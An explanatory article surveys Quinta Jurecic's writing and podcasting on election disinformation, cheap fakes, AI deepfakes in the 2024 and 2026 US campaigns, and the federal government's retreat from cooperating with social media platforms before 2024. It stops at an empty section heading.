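# Quinta Jurecic on disinformation, elections and synthetic media

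## Who is Quinta Jurecic, and what is her work on election disinformation?

Quinta Jurecic is an American journalist who writes about law, politics and the internet. She is a staff writer at The Atlantic and previously spent most of a decade at Lawfare, a publication on national security law. In her work on elections, she examines how false and manipulated material reaches voters, whether it changes their minds, and what the US government, the courts and social media companies can do about it. Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election, which took place as she was starting out, is the background to nearly all of this work.

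### Career

Jurecic earned a degree in government from Wesleyan University in 2015. According to the Brookings Institution's *Jurecic CV for Brookings* (2021), she joined the Washington research institute as a research assistant in July 2016 and became an associate editor at Lawfare the same month. From August 2017 to January 2018 she was an editorial writer at the Washington Post, where she wrote unsigned editorials on law and national politics. She also wrote signed opinion pieces there, including a November 2017 column titled "Facebook, Twitter, and Google put our ugliness on the market."

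She returned to Lawfare in January 2018 as deputy managing editor and was managing editor from that April until May 2021, when she became a senior editor there and a fellow at Brookings. She also began contributing essays to The Atlantic in May 2018. WNYC's *Quinta Jurecic* page still listed all three affiliations for a radio appearance on April 21, 2025, so her staff job at The Atlantic began after that date. Lawfare's *Quinta Jurecic* biography now lists her Lawfare and Brookings posts as former ones.

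Jurecic has written about disinformation continually, though it is not her main subject. Most of her articles up to 2021 concern the Mueller investigation, Donald Trump's impeachments and the independence of the Justice Department. In February 2018 she and several colleagues analyzed Special Counsel Robert Mueller's indictment over the Russian influence campaign, and that September she and the law professor Danielle Citron published a paper on how platforms moderate content. Articles on doctored video followed in 2019 and 2020, including one on a series of cheap fakes late in the 2020 campaign. She wrote her two main articles on the 2024 election with Eugenia Lostri, a senior editor at Lawfare.

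### Lawfare and Arbiters of Truth

Benjamin Wittes, a former Washington Post editorial writer, and the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Robert Chesney founded Lawfare as a blog in September 2010. It is now a nonprofit multimedia publication on national security, law and policy, according to Newsjunkie. The Washington Times notes that many of its contributors are law professors, law students and former officials of the George W. Bush and Obama administrations. Their backgrounds help to explain why Jurecic tends to ask which institution has the authority to act on a falsehood, and spends less time on the psychology of the people who believe it.

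Her main outlet for this work was a podcast. Jurecic (2019), in *Introducing the Arbiters of Truth*, announced a Lawfare series on disinformation and misinformation ahead of the 2020 election. The series took its name from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote after the 2016 vote that his company did not want to be "arbiters of truth." Her original co-hosts were Evelyn Douek and Kate Klonick, who study the law of online speech, and Alina Polyakova, who studies Russian influence. Their first episode discussed what "disinformation" and "misinformation" mean, how big a problem fake news is, and whether effective content moderation is possible. In Lawfare's *What Fresh Disinformation Hell Awaits in 2020?* (2020), the four looked back on their first few months and discussed whether Twitter should hide or remove the president's posts.

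The series' hosts and subject both changed. Polyakova later returned as a guest, and Douek and Jurecic hosted many of the episodes from 2021 and 2022. Matt Perault, a technology policy researcher, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, hosted some of the later ones. By 2022 Lawfare was describing the series as about "the online information ecosystem," and its *Latest in Arbiters of Truth* page includes episodes on a TikTok ban, platforms' legal immunity and libel by chatbots. The old episodes are now in the feed of Scaling Laws, an AI podcast that Frazier and Rozenshtein launched with themselves as hosts (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2025, *Lawfare Presents*).

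The evidence for Jurecic's views comes from her signed articles and her interviews. The articles are firmer evidence, although outsiders can't tell which author wrote a given sentence in a joint article. The interviews need more care, because an interviewer restates a guest's argument to draw it out and raises objections she may not share. In the October 2024 episode *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued that anxious Western press coverage had helped a Russian operation win money from the Kremlin. Jurecic replied that this sounded like "almost a perpetual motion machine." The phrase was hers, but she was using it to summarize Rid's claim. She also gave her own opinions in the conversation, and these can count as evidence of her views, with some allowance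 for the fact that she was speaking off the cuff.

### The terms

Writers on this subject use its vocabulary loosely. The meanings here are these:

- Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads in order to deceive. Doppelganger, the Russian operation Rid studied, copied the Washington Post's website and planted one invented story among links to the paper's real ones.
- Misinformation is false or misleading material that people spread without meaning to deceive. In 2020 a rumor held that election workers in Maricopa County, Arizona, had tricked voters into marking ballots with Sharpie pens that the machines could not read. A voter who believed the rumor and passed it on was spreading misinformation.
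- A foreign influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort by a foreign state to shape opinion or politics in another country. According to the Justice Department, Iranian hackers in 2020 sent American voters threatening emails that claimed to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group.
- Synthetic media is audio, images or video that software has generated or altered, now usually with AI. In a June 2023 memo, staff at the contractor behind Doppelganger gave instructions to put memes through AI tools in the styles of Monet and Kandinsky.
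- A deepfake is realistic AI-made audio or video of a person doing or saying something that the person never did or said. A cloned voice in which a candidate appears to drop out of the race would be one.
- A cheap fake is misleading media that someone makes with ordinary editing, such as cutting or slowing. The slowed-down video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, which Jurecic wrote about with Chesney and Citron in May 2019, is the standard case.

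The first two differ by intent, which outsiders can rarely see, and the same sentence can switch between them several times as people repost it. Scholars also define disinformation more narrowly. *Brief History of the Disinformation Age* limits the term to intentional falsehoods or distortions, often presented as news, that serve political goals such as discrediting opponents or influencing voters.

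### Russia's interference in 2016

In 2016 Russia ran two separate efforts that people often conflate. The Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company known as a "troll farm," posted on social media. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, broke into the accounts of the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's campaign, and the stolen messages then became public.

The troll farm's posts had to persuade or inflame users directly, while the leaks needed journalists, who found the messages newsworthy and brought them to a far larger audience. The leaked emails were also largely authentic, so the GRU's work was a foreign influence operation but mostly not disinformation. The Russians hid who was supplying the material and why, but fact-checking does little against such an operation because readers were mostly seeing real correspondence.

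Jurecic is cautious about the effect of the posts. In *Why Is the Government Fleeing Key Tech Partnerships Before 2024?*, Jurecic and Lostri (2024) wrote that it "remains unclear" how far the Internet Research Agency influenced American voters, and they set the GRU's leak aside as raising "different questions." They added that government efforts against online propaganda can reflect "an unearned level of certainty" about how well the propaganda worked. These concessions carry some weight because the article's main purpose is to defend cooperation between the government and the platforms.

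She went further in the Rid interview eight months later, saying that the troll farm's effect was very hard to measure and that "to the extent that it can be measured, it probably wasn't" effective. She called the GRU's leak "arguably" the most effective influence operation of that year because it "played the press" and got into the headlines.

Rid agreed and offered a thought experiment in which nobody had ever exposed either operation and each team had to prove its worth to its bosses. The GRU's officers could point to weeks of news coverage that would not otherwise have existed. The troll farm would have only its engagement figures, which Rid considers unimpressive. The experiment distinguishes the two operations by the attention they drew. The leaked emails did receive heavy coverage, but how many votes it changed is still a guess, and neither Jurecic nor Rid gave an estimate.

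### Bernstein's critique

The alarm about disinformation may have been out of proportion if the best-known Russian campaign of the decade had no measurable effect on voters. Joe Bernstein, then a reporter at BuzzFeed News, argued that the alarm was excessive in the September 2021 issue of Harper's Magazine, and he defended his argument to Douek and Jurecic on Arbiters of Truth. Lawfare's *The Disinformation Industrial Complex* (2021) summarizes his position as being that worry about bad information attracts much more attention and money than the problem merits, and that the field, which he called "Big Disinformation," has weak intellectual foundations.

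Bernstein's argument starts with advertising. The part of his essay that History News Network reprinted as *Selling the Story of Disinformation* goes back to 1952, when Republican donors paid a Madison Avenue firm for the first series of television spots in a presidential race. Dwight Eisenhower won 442 electoral votes, and Bernstein thinks he would probably have won without spending anything on television. But the ad industry needed people, above all the businesses buying its ads, to believe that the right message reliably moves an audience, so it borrowed the language of laboratory psychology to persuade them.

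Facebook inherited that pitch. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Most Information About Disinformation Is Misinformation*, which reproduces long parts of the essay, Bernstein points out that a company that makes its money selling persuasion could hardly claim that nothing on its site persuades anyone. Its fiercest critics therefore came to share its central premise, that platforms have a special power over their users. He suspects the critics have interests too. Universities, newspapers and think tanks lost authority when the internet broke their hold on information, and a disinformation crisis gives them a reason to ask for it back and offers a comfortable explanation for Brexit and Trump.

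Bernstein cites a 2019 analysis by political scientists at Princeton and New York University, which found that more than 90 percent of the Facebook users they examined had never shared an article from a fake news site. He also cites researchers at Stanford and New York University, who calculated in 2017 that if one fake article persuaded people about as well as one television campaign ad, the fake news in their database would have shifted the 2016 vote by hundredths of a percentage point. That is far less than Trump's margin in the states that decided the election. Bernstein adds that a 2018 review of the research literature faulted the field for lacking solid data on how far disinformation reaches, not explaining why opinions change, and never settling its definitions. He writes that the terms, in their crudest use, are jargon for "things I disagree with."

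The figures are good evidence against the story that fabricated articles elected Trump, but they cover less than the essay's tone implies. The 2017 result assumes that a fake story and a campaign ad persuade equally well, which nobody has shown. Figures on sharing also don't measure how many people saw the stories. And both studies count only articles from fake news sites, while the sitting president himself promoted the most damaging falsehood of the next election, that Democrats had stolen it. Jurecic and Lostri connect those lies and rumors to the violence of January 6, 2021. A count of links to fabricated news would miss most of that, although Bernstein could fairly answer that a lie from the president is poor evidence that Facebook has special power.

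He argues that certain people respond to certain propaganda in certain circumstances, and that the platforms are one factor. Techdirt goes further in its own comment, treating disinformation as a symptom of deeper failures in education, health care and the economy.

Later research partly supports his view. Talpos (2024), in *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, describes a review of behavioral science that researchers from four universities and Microsoft published in Nature that June. They listed three common misperceptions: that the average person sees a great deal of false and inflammatory content, that algorithms drive this exposure, and that social media is the main cause of many wider social problems. The first concerns only the average person, so a small minority may still see a great deal of such content.

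Lawfare's notes for the 2021 episode end with the question "is he right?" and include no answer from either host. Jurecic answered in October 2024, when she brought up the Harper's essay while talking to Rid. She accepted its point about incentives, that a story about Russian disinformation gets a journalist clicks and that exposing an operation can help a nonprofit raise money. But she rejected the conclusion that people are just "getting spun up about nothing," because "there clearly is something there." As the co-host of a podcast about disinformation, she had an obvious interest in saying so, but the documents under discussion supported her claim that something was there. They showed that a contractor with about a hundred staff was working for the Kremlin and cloning Western news sites.

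Those documents reminded Jurecic of how American nonprofits show their funders that their work has impact. The contractor's staff compiled their press clippings to impress the people who paid them, and Rid found one spreadsheet listing 163 reports. Jurecic wondered whether coverage might do some good if it led with how few people had clicked. Rid thought that only specialists should hear about some operations and that editors would have to judge which. Jurecic worried that the public no longer trusts the institutions that would make that judgment.

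## How dangerous are doctored and AI-generated media in her account?

Jurecic treats doctored recordings as a real danger to elections, but she thinks the danger depends mostly on who shares them and whether that person faces consequences. She made this case two months before the 2020 election with Jacob Schulz, then an associate editor at Lawfare. *Thirty-Six Hours of Cheapfakes* (Jurecic and Schulz, 2020) examined three misleading videos that senior Republicans and the Trump campaign had posted on August 30 and 31. All three were cheap fakes attacking Joe Biden, the Democratic nominee.

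### Three videos in 36 hours

Steve Scalise, the second-ranking Republican in the House, posted the first video. It came from a conversation between Biden and Ady Barkan, an activist with ALS who spoke through a computerized voice. Barkan asked whether they agreed "that we can redirect some of the funding," and Biden, who had just explained that this was different from defunding the police, said yes. Scalise's version added the words "for police" to Barkan's question. Nobody established how the editor made them. The Washington Post suggested at first that the editor had reused a clip of Barkan saying "police," while Barkan suspected that Scalise's team had found the same voice generator he used. The splice was hard to notice because viewers normally check speech against a speaker's lips, and Barkan's did not move.

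The second came from Dan Scavino, the White House deputy chief of staff for communications. In it, Biden appears to doze off during a television interview while the anchor tells him to wake up. The video's maker had taken a 2011 interview with the singer Harry Belafonte, put Biden in Belafonte's place and added snoring. The maker, who apparently lived in Denmark, told BuzzFeed News that the video was a parody and that the original had a notice saying so, but Scavino's copy had none.

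The third, a three-second video from the Trump campaign account @TrumpWarRoom, showed Biden saying, "You won't be safe in Joe Biden's America." Biden had been quoting the message Trump and Mike Pence were running on, but the campaign cut the beginning of his sentence.

Twitter responded most firmly, labeling all three videos "manipulated media" and stopping users from liking, retweeting or replying to the War Room post. However, the label disappeared when someone quoted a labeled post in a new one. Facebook marked Scavino's video as false but apparently did nothing about Scalise's, which Scalise eventually deleted from both sites. YouTube took down the sleeping video and left the War Room clip up. Scavino's post had more than two million views before a copyright complaint led to its removal from Twitter.

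Jurecic and Schulz called this "genuine progress," since Twitter had done nothing about the Pelosi video in 2019. But the company acted only after journalists, and in one case Barkan, pointed out the edits. By then the videos had spread. They argued that even very strict moderation would fail without a strong norm against using fakes. They wrote that the real limit is "whether or not the relevant actors feel any shame or expect any consequence."

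They saw little sign of either. Scavino had received Twitter's first "manipulated media" label that March, for another Biden video. Scalise conceded on Fox that the clip "shouldn't have been edited" but did not apologize. The War Room account mocked "triggered journalists who can't take a joke about their candidate." A label could even help the politician who received it by giving them grounds to complain of censorship. The House Ethics Committee had warned members that posting deceptive video might break House rules, but it said nothing in the days after Scalise's post.

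These episodes are better evidence of shamelessness than of danger. Scavino repeated the tactic after a public correction, but it is unclear how many viewers believed any of the videos. The figure of two million views counts plays, including some by people who were curious about the controversy. Jurecic and Schulz also wrote that people tend to believe even a hasty edit if it confirms their worldview. If so, many of the people the videos fooled probably opposed Biden already.

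### The liar's dividend

A year earlier, Jurecic had put more of the burden on campaigns and platforms. In *About That Pelosi Video*, Chesney, Citron and Jurecic (2019) urged candidates to prepare for "attack fakes" as they prepare for attack ads. They wanted campaigns to denounce the use of such fakes and to have people ready to prove what a candidate really said, with direct contacts at each large platform. Platforms, they argued, should forbid video that would probably mislead a reasonable viewer about what a candidate said or did, perhaps with an exception for labeled parody.

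They were more cautious about enforcement and wanted platforms to remove only the most extreme and obvious cases. Platforms would leave most altered videos up but recommend them less and put a screen in front of them. Users would have to acknowledge on that screen that the platform had found the video to be meaningfully altered. Twitter's labels in 2020 were a milder version of this, and the officials posted their fakes anyway. That may be why Jurecic and Schulz turned to norms.

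The 2019 article also includes a figure that suggests publicizing fakes in order to defeat them may help spread them. According to Biz Stone, a co-founder of Twitter, only 300 people on Twitter had watched the doctored Pelosi video before news outlets began reporting on it. Rid complained to Jurecic in 2024 of much the same problem with coverage of Russian operations. The Pelosi video reached millions of views on Facebook, though, and Stone's figure doesn't show how many of those came from the news coverage.

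Publicity has a second harmful effect, which Chesney and Citron named the liar's dividend. As people learn that recordings can be faked, they grow more doubtful of real ones too. A politician caught on a genuine tape can then call it a forgery and expect some of the public to agree, even if no fake of the event exists. Chesney and colleagues pointed out that Trump had already suggested in private that the authentic *Access Hollywood* tape was faked, and expected he might soon do so in public. Jurecic and Schulz returned to the idea in 2020 without using the term. They wrote that readers who could no longer keep track of which videos were real might give up trying, which would help politicians who want to cast doubt on evidence of their own conduct.

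Two podcast interviews from 2020 covered the same questions. In the January episode *Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron on Deep Fakes* (Patja, Chesney and Citron, 2020), Douek and Jurecic discussed their guests' 2018 paper on the threat deepfakes pose to privacy, democracy and national security. They then used doctored videos of Pelosi and Biden to discuss how deepfakes differ from simpler edits. The Biden video was probably a 13-second clip from that month in which he seems to praise "our European culture." In the full speech, he traced lax American attitudes toward domestic violence back to English common law.

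In July the two hosts spoke with Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who develops ways to detect altered images. *Hany Farid on Deep Fakes, Doctored Photos and Disinformation* (Patja, Douek and colleagues, 2020) covers how much of the danger comes from the technology and how much from platforms that amplify incendiary material. It also covers whether companies should remove disinformation as aggressively as they remove child sexual abuse material, which Farid had helped them detect. That comparison is difficult to apply to cheap fakes. Abuse material is illegal wherever it appears, but the War Room clip used only real footage of Biden, and a news program could lawfully show the same three seconds to explain the trick.

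### Generative AI and political advertising

By late 2023, software could cheaply produce a passable imitation of a politician's voice or face. Jurecic and Lostri discussed what this meant for campaigns in *Will Generative AI Reshape Elections?* (Jurecic, Lostri and colleagues, 2023) with Scott Babwah Brennen and Matt Perault, then at the University of North Carolina's Center on Technology Policy. They asked which concerns were overstated and which deserved more attention. Perault has since become head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

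The guests had just completed a report on the subject, Brennen and Perault's *The new political ad machine* (dated 2024). They sorted the public's fears into four kinds:

- Scale: cheaper production could mean many more deceptive ads.
- Authenticity: falsehoods could look more realistic or seem to come from a trustworthy source.
- Personalization: advertisers could tailor a deceptive message to small groups.
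- Bias: the ads could reproduce racial, gender or national prejudices in the AI models.

They then compared these fears with existing research, most of it about older kinds of advertising and misinformation. They concluded that people often overstate how persuasive political ads and online falsehoods are. Ads probably affect turnout and fundraising more than they change minds. They thought the risk was greatest in small local races, where voters know little about the candidates, there are few competing ads and reporters pay little attention. They also thought the worry about bias was justified. They doubted that watermarks or disclaimers would help much, and they acknowledged large gaps in the research.

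In *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI* (2023), Perault and Brennen argued that it makes little difference whether someone made a deceptive image with an AI model or with Photoshop, so the law should address the harm to the election. Their ten recommendations follow from this. They proposed that Congress and the states outlaw voter suppression, that governments pay for enforcement of existing civil rights law and for digital literacy programs, that local officials "flood the zone" with accurate information, and that the Federal Election Commission advise advertisers on bias. The other five proposals are meant to gather more evidence through studies of AI ads and of liability rules, trials of possible policies, public archives of political ads, and reports on what campaigns' vendors spend on advertising.

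Jurecic's 2020 article is compatible with much of this, since she and Schulz had also argued that a crude edit can serve the same purpose as a deepfake. But Brennen and Perault were more skeptical that such media persuade people, and they focused on small races, while all three 2020 videos attacked a presidential nominee.

Jurecic's signed comments on generative AI in the 2024 election were brief. In their February article on the government's retreat from working with platforms, she and Lostri gave it one sentence, on the "potential chaos" it could cause, after a longer account of Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations. Jurecic did not mention AI or deepfakes in her section of Lawfare's annual review that December, Wittes and Orpett's *The Year That Was* (2024). She was more concerned about the rumors that followed Hurricane Helene and about researchers' loss of access to platform data.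 She may have left AI out partly because Kevin Frazier covered it in a separate section. He was more alarmed and wrote that AI had "already accelerated the creation and spread" of false information.

### The 2024 elections

The best-known test of these fears is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For example, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

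They estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI in each of the 39 deceptive cases, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. The most famous case was a robocall in which an imitation of Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary, which a human impersonator could have recorded. They also cited the News Literacy Project, whose collection of falsehoods about the 2024 US election had seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-made items. One of the cheap fakes slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur, as someone had done with Pelosi's five years earlier.

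Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the result to distribution. AI makes a falsehood easier to produce, but it doesn't provide an audience, and the most likely audience is people who already agree. The 2020 videos fit this explanation well. Scalise, Scavino and the Trump campaign had followers and press attention that an anonymous account lacks, and they needed only simple edits.

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organization based in Switzerland, reached a gloomier conclusion. Its report *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) draws on 215 incidents. The panel found that 80 percent of the 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024 had at least one incident involving generative AI. It classified 69 percent of the incidents as having a harmful role. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of them and foreign actors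 a fifth, while 46 percent had no known source.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A single incident is enough to put a country in the 80 percent, so that figure measures how widely the technology had spread and is weak evidence of how much of it voters saw. The panel collected its incidents from media reports, and Inga Trauthig, the scientist who led the work, described the 69 percent as incidents "portrayed as having a harmful role." Kapoor and Narayanan instead judged whether the maker meant to deceive. Neither team measured votes, and Trauthig said the effect on particular elections remains hard to measure.

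Both collections also depend on someone noticing the AI. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes an archive of 71 examples, including a deepfake attack ad from a political action committee and deceptively altered images from a candidate for governor. CSMaP, a research center at New York University, also published the article, in which the researchers warn that even a collection of almost 500 examples is "nowhere near representative." Google and Meta label some AI-made political content but don't release the labels in a form researchers can download and count. A fake that fooled everyone in a county race would be in none of these databases, and Brennen and Perault expected the most harm in small races.

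The reviews also reveal little about the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan call it a real danger but set it aside as a separate problem. Counting fakes can't detect it, because it occurs when people dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI far more openly in the next cycle. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with spending of at least $19.7 million (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By September 4, it had found at least 164, with spending of just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80 percent of the ads, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11 percent.

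Campaigns had spent almost $3 billion on advertising by August 9, the project reported in *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), so the known AI ads made up less than 3 percent of the total. The researchers stress that they are undercounting AI ads. Many of the ads are also not deepfakes. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes one that attacked Michigan Democrats in the style of a video game.

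Some were deepfakes of opponents. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released one of the Democratic incumbent, Jon Ossoff. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, appears to read out his old social media posts. PolitiFact (2026) found that the posts were real but that Talarico never recorded the video. The words "AI-generated" appear in small type in a lower corner, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). It is unclear how the rule that Jurecic proposed with Chesney and Citron applies to this ad, because Talarico did write the words and a viewer would be wrong only in thinking that he read them to a camera.

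These ads weaken one part of the reassuring case from 2024. A campaign could always hire an impressionist, but the result would not have looked like Talarico himself. The ads fit Jurecic and Schulz's argument rather well, since party organizations and candidates again used the fakes under their own names.

It is less clear whether such ads hurt the campaigns that run them. Some political operatives told Axios that voters can usually spot AI and may punish a campaign for trying to mislead them. Brennen, by then at New York University, tested something similar in 2024 and found that AI labels hurt the candidates who used the technology, as he explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). That gives campaigns a reason to leave the label off. In the Wesleyan Media Project's September list, 69 percent of the ads had no AI disclaimer.

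The White House has gone further than the campaigns. Donald Trump's second administration is the first to use AI imagery in everyday communication, according to *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025). Most of it is plainly unreal, such as a video of Trump in a crown flying a jet over protesters. But in January 2026 the White House circulated a realistic altered image of the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears after an arrest. It responded to criticism by vowing that "the memes will continue" (Huamani, 2026). In 2020, by contrast, Scalise admitted that the video shouldn't have been edited.

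### Persuasion

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, argue that fears about AI and elections are overblown because mass persuasion is hard with any tool. Voters are difficult to reach, and their circumstances and existing loyalties matter more than what they see online. The Wesleyan Media Project's totals can't test that argument because they record what campaigns spent, not how voters responded.

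Talking with an AI chatbot can shift a person's opinions, but a campaign would have to find voters willing to do it. A chatbot that argues honestly also deceives nobody, so its persuasive power is mostly outside the problem Jurecic described in 2019 and 2020, when she wrote about politicians passing off altered video as real.

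## Why did she object to the government's withdrawal before the 2024 election?

Jurecic objected because she believed federal agencies were giving up useful work on election falsehoods to avoid Republican criticism, while the threat remained. She and Lostri made this case in two Lawfare articles, published on February 27 and November 1, 2024. Between the two articles, the agencies resumed exposing foreign influence operations, and did so faster than in past elections. But they still left most domestic falsehoods to local election offices, which became Jurecic and Lostri's main complaint in the second article.

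### How the 2020 system worked

When Russia interfered in the 2016 election, the government had intelligence about foreign operations and the companies could see what accounts on their platforms were doing, but neither had access to the other's information. Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer at the time, later recalled, "We had no help from the government."

The federal government set up several channels to close that gap. In 2017 the FBI created the Foreign Influence Task Force, which gave social media companies intelligence on foreign influence operations. The Department of Homeland Security declared election systems critical infrastructure the same year, and CISA, an agency within the department, took on helping to protect them. EI-ISAC, a department-funded service for state and local election offices, followed in 2018. In 2020 academic and private researchers formed the Election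 Integrity Partnership, which tracked election rumors and reported some of them to platforms.

Jurecic and Lostri illustrate the foreign side of this system with the fake Proud Boys emails of October 2020. According to the Justice Department, the two Iranian hackers behind the emails had first gained unauthorized access to voter information through a state election website. The FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publicly blamed Iran that month. The FBI also alerted Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, which removed related material. The hackers also sent politicians, campaign workers and journalists supposed evidence that Democrats were exploiting security flaws to steal votes. Jurecic and Lostri point out that even a failed cyberattack of this kind can damage confidence in the election result.

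The Sharpie rumor in Maricopa County started within the United States, and election offices and researchers did more of the work. Local officials could report such a rumor to EI-ISAC, which was a central clearinghouse. The Election Integrity Partnership followed its spread and alerted platforms to posts that might break their rules. CISA debunked it on a website called Rumor Control. Kim Wyman, a former election adviser at CISA, explained in Axios' *GOP criticism of top cybersecurity agency could hurt election security* (2024) that local officials need a go-between because they don't have the time or staff to call Facebook or X about every conspiracy theory they see.

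The evidence that the system worked is mostly about removals. In March 2021 ODNI credited information sharing with getting accounts secretly run by Russia and Iran quickly reviewed and often removed. This was the government's assessment of its own program, and it did not measure what voters believed. The domestic record is worse. Trump fired CISA's director, Chris Krebs, on November 17, 2020, after the agency rebutted claims of fraud, and the claims kept spreading until January 6. Jurecic and Lostri admit this failure but still consider the system "a major step forward from 2016."

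### The withdrawal

CISA pulled back first. It had no contact with social media companies during the 2022 midterms, according to NPR reporting that Jurecic and Lostri cite, and it updated Rumor Control less often. Jen Easterly, who then ran the agency, said in June 2023 that the risk of dealing with the platforms was not "worth any benefit." She also thought that state and local officials could contact the companies themselves and that CISA had better uses for its resources.

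The FBI stopped its briefings in July 2023, when a federal judge restricted contact between the government and platforms in the lawsuit that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. It stopped even though the order made exceptions for national security threats and foreign attempts to influence elections, which covered most of the task force's work. The bureau did not resume the briefings when the Supreme Court suspended the restrictions in October, and Justice Department lawyers apparently had to approve and supervise any new contact. Meta announced in November that it had received no federal information on foreign election interference since July.

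The following March, a senior CISA official told reporters that the agency had "not been in touch" with social media companies about election security, according to CyberScoop's *CISA* (2024). Mark Warner, the Democratic chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the administration's lawyers were "way too cautious."

By then EI-ISAC was working only on cybersecurity, so election offices no longer had a place to report rumors. A Florida elections supervisor complained to NPR that officials can take on only so many jobs before their work suffers.

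The researchers were under pressure too. In January 2023 the new Republican majority in the House authorized a Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, led by Jim Jordan of Ohio. The subcommittee investigated academics who had worked with the Election Integrity Partnership and accused them of helping to censor conservatives. Kate Starbird, a University of Washington professor whose center took part in the partnership, wrote that the campaign was "already having a chilling effect" on the field. In June 2024 Stanford withdrew its support from the research center that had led the partnership.

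Jurecic and Lostri blame the whole retreat on this backlash. That explanation fits the timing of the FBI's retreat better than CISA's, because CISA had already pulled back in 2022, before the injunction and the creation of Jordan's subcommittee. But the lawsuit had begun by then, and Easterly's remark about risk suggests that politics, as well as its budget, influenced the agency.

### The harms and the concessions

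In their view, the most immediate harm was that platforms would enter the 2024 campaign without intelligence they had come to rely on. Meta was still finding foreign networks, including one based in China that targeted Jordan and other politicians from both parties.

They also feared that the damage would spread to cybersecurity. The government depends on private companies to warn it of attacks, and companies may stop cooperating if cooperation gets their employees harassed or summoned before Congress. Jurecic and Lostri cited a December 2023 hearing at which Jordan's subcommittee criticized the Cyber Threat Intelligence League as an agent of censorship. The league is a nonprofit that helps protect hospitals and similar organizations from hackers. After the hearing, Politico reported that participants in a CISA program against cybercrime doubted the agency would defend them if they became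 the next target.

This fear had not come true by November, as Jurecic and Lostri (2024) acknowledged in their second article, *What Does it Mean to Ensure Election Integrity in 2024?* CISA was now paying more attention to cybersecurity. Its staff ran exercises with election officials and inspected the physical security of their offices. Jurecic and Lostri suspected that the agency preferred this work partly because it caused less controversy, and they doubted the calm would last. Right-wing influencers had already made baseless accusations of election interference over a cybersecurity exercise that happened to fall on Election Day.

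The authors did not want to restore the old system unchanged. They accepted that nobody knew how far the government could lawfully go in jawboning, and that the practice could threaten free speech in some situations. They also counted the Disinformation Governance Board, which Homeland Security set up and soon closed, among the government's mistakes. But they never set out rules for a better system. Lindsay Gorman, a former White House adviser, was more specific. She suggested to CyberScoop in January 2024 that federal experts could analyze suspect media for local officials without recommending that anyone take it down.

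### The Bucks County and Georgia videos

Some contacts had resumed by the time of the second article. NBC reported in March 2024 that the FBI task force was talking to companies again, and the bureau published its guidelines for these contacts in August. Its spokesperson stressed that companies were free to decide what to do with the information. The Justice Department acknowledged help from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Meta in a case against three members of Iran's Revolutionary Guard over the hacking of Trump's campaign. One official told the New Yorker that, compared with the past, the new openness was like "standing there naked."

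About two weeks before Election Day, a video appeared online that purported to show someone destroying ballots marked for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The county's board of elections and its Republican Party quickly called it a fake. Many people replying to the party's post on X asked how the county could be so sure. The next day, ODNI, the FBI and CISA announced that Russian actors had "manufactured and amplified" the video, and noted that local officials had already debunked it. According to NPR, users reposted the video hundreds of thousands of times and the two local corrections far less often.

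That comparison shows how poorly the corrections spread on X, but it can't show how many people believed the video. Some people share a fake to mock it, and voters may also have learned the truth from news coverage.

A video aimed at Georgia appeared on October 31, supposedly showing Haitian immigrants who had received American IDs so that they could vote illegally. Experts soon linked it to a Russian actor. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, told the public that it was false and asked X to remove it, and the three federal agencies confirmed Russia's involvement. X took the video down the next morning. By then, Jurecic and Lostri wrote, the account that spread it had gained 650,000 followers, and critics on the right were calling Raffensperger's request a "censorship demand."

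Jurecic and Lostri do not attribute either video to AI. They focus on who answered each one and how quickly. But both videos were Russian, so they don't test the gap that worried Jurecic and Lostri most, which was in the federal response to domestic rumors. Federal agencies could publicly identify the source of the Bucks County video within about a day because it was foreign. If a local activist had made it, the intelligence agencies would have had no authority to rebut it, and CISA had largely given up responding to domestic rumors. The county would have had to rely on its own corrections.

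CISA defended this division of labor. Cait Conley, its election lead, argued that state and local officials know their own procedures best and that voters trust them. In CyberScoop's *CISA moves away from trying to influence content moderation decisions*, she called New Hampshire's response to the fake Biden robocall a "textbook example" of how to respond. Jurecic and Lostri agree that local officials are the best source, but say many lack the money and time to reach voters. Many states have also banned private grants to election offices, after conspiracy theories about the grants those offices received in 2020. An official who spots a falsehood must now use the same complaint form as everyone else, with less assurance that the platform will read it.

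### The charge of censorship

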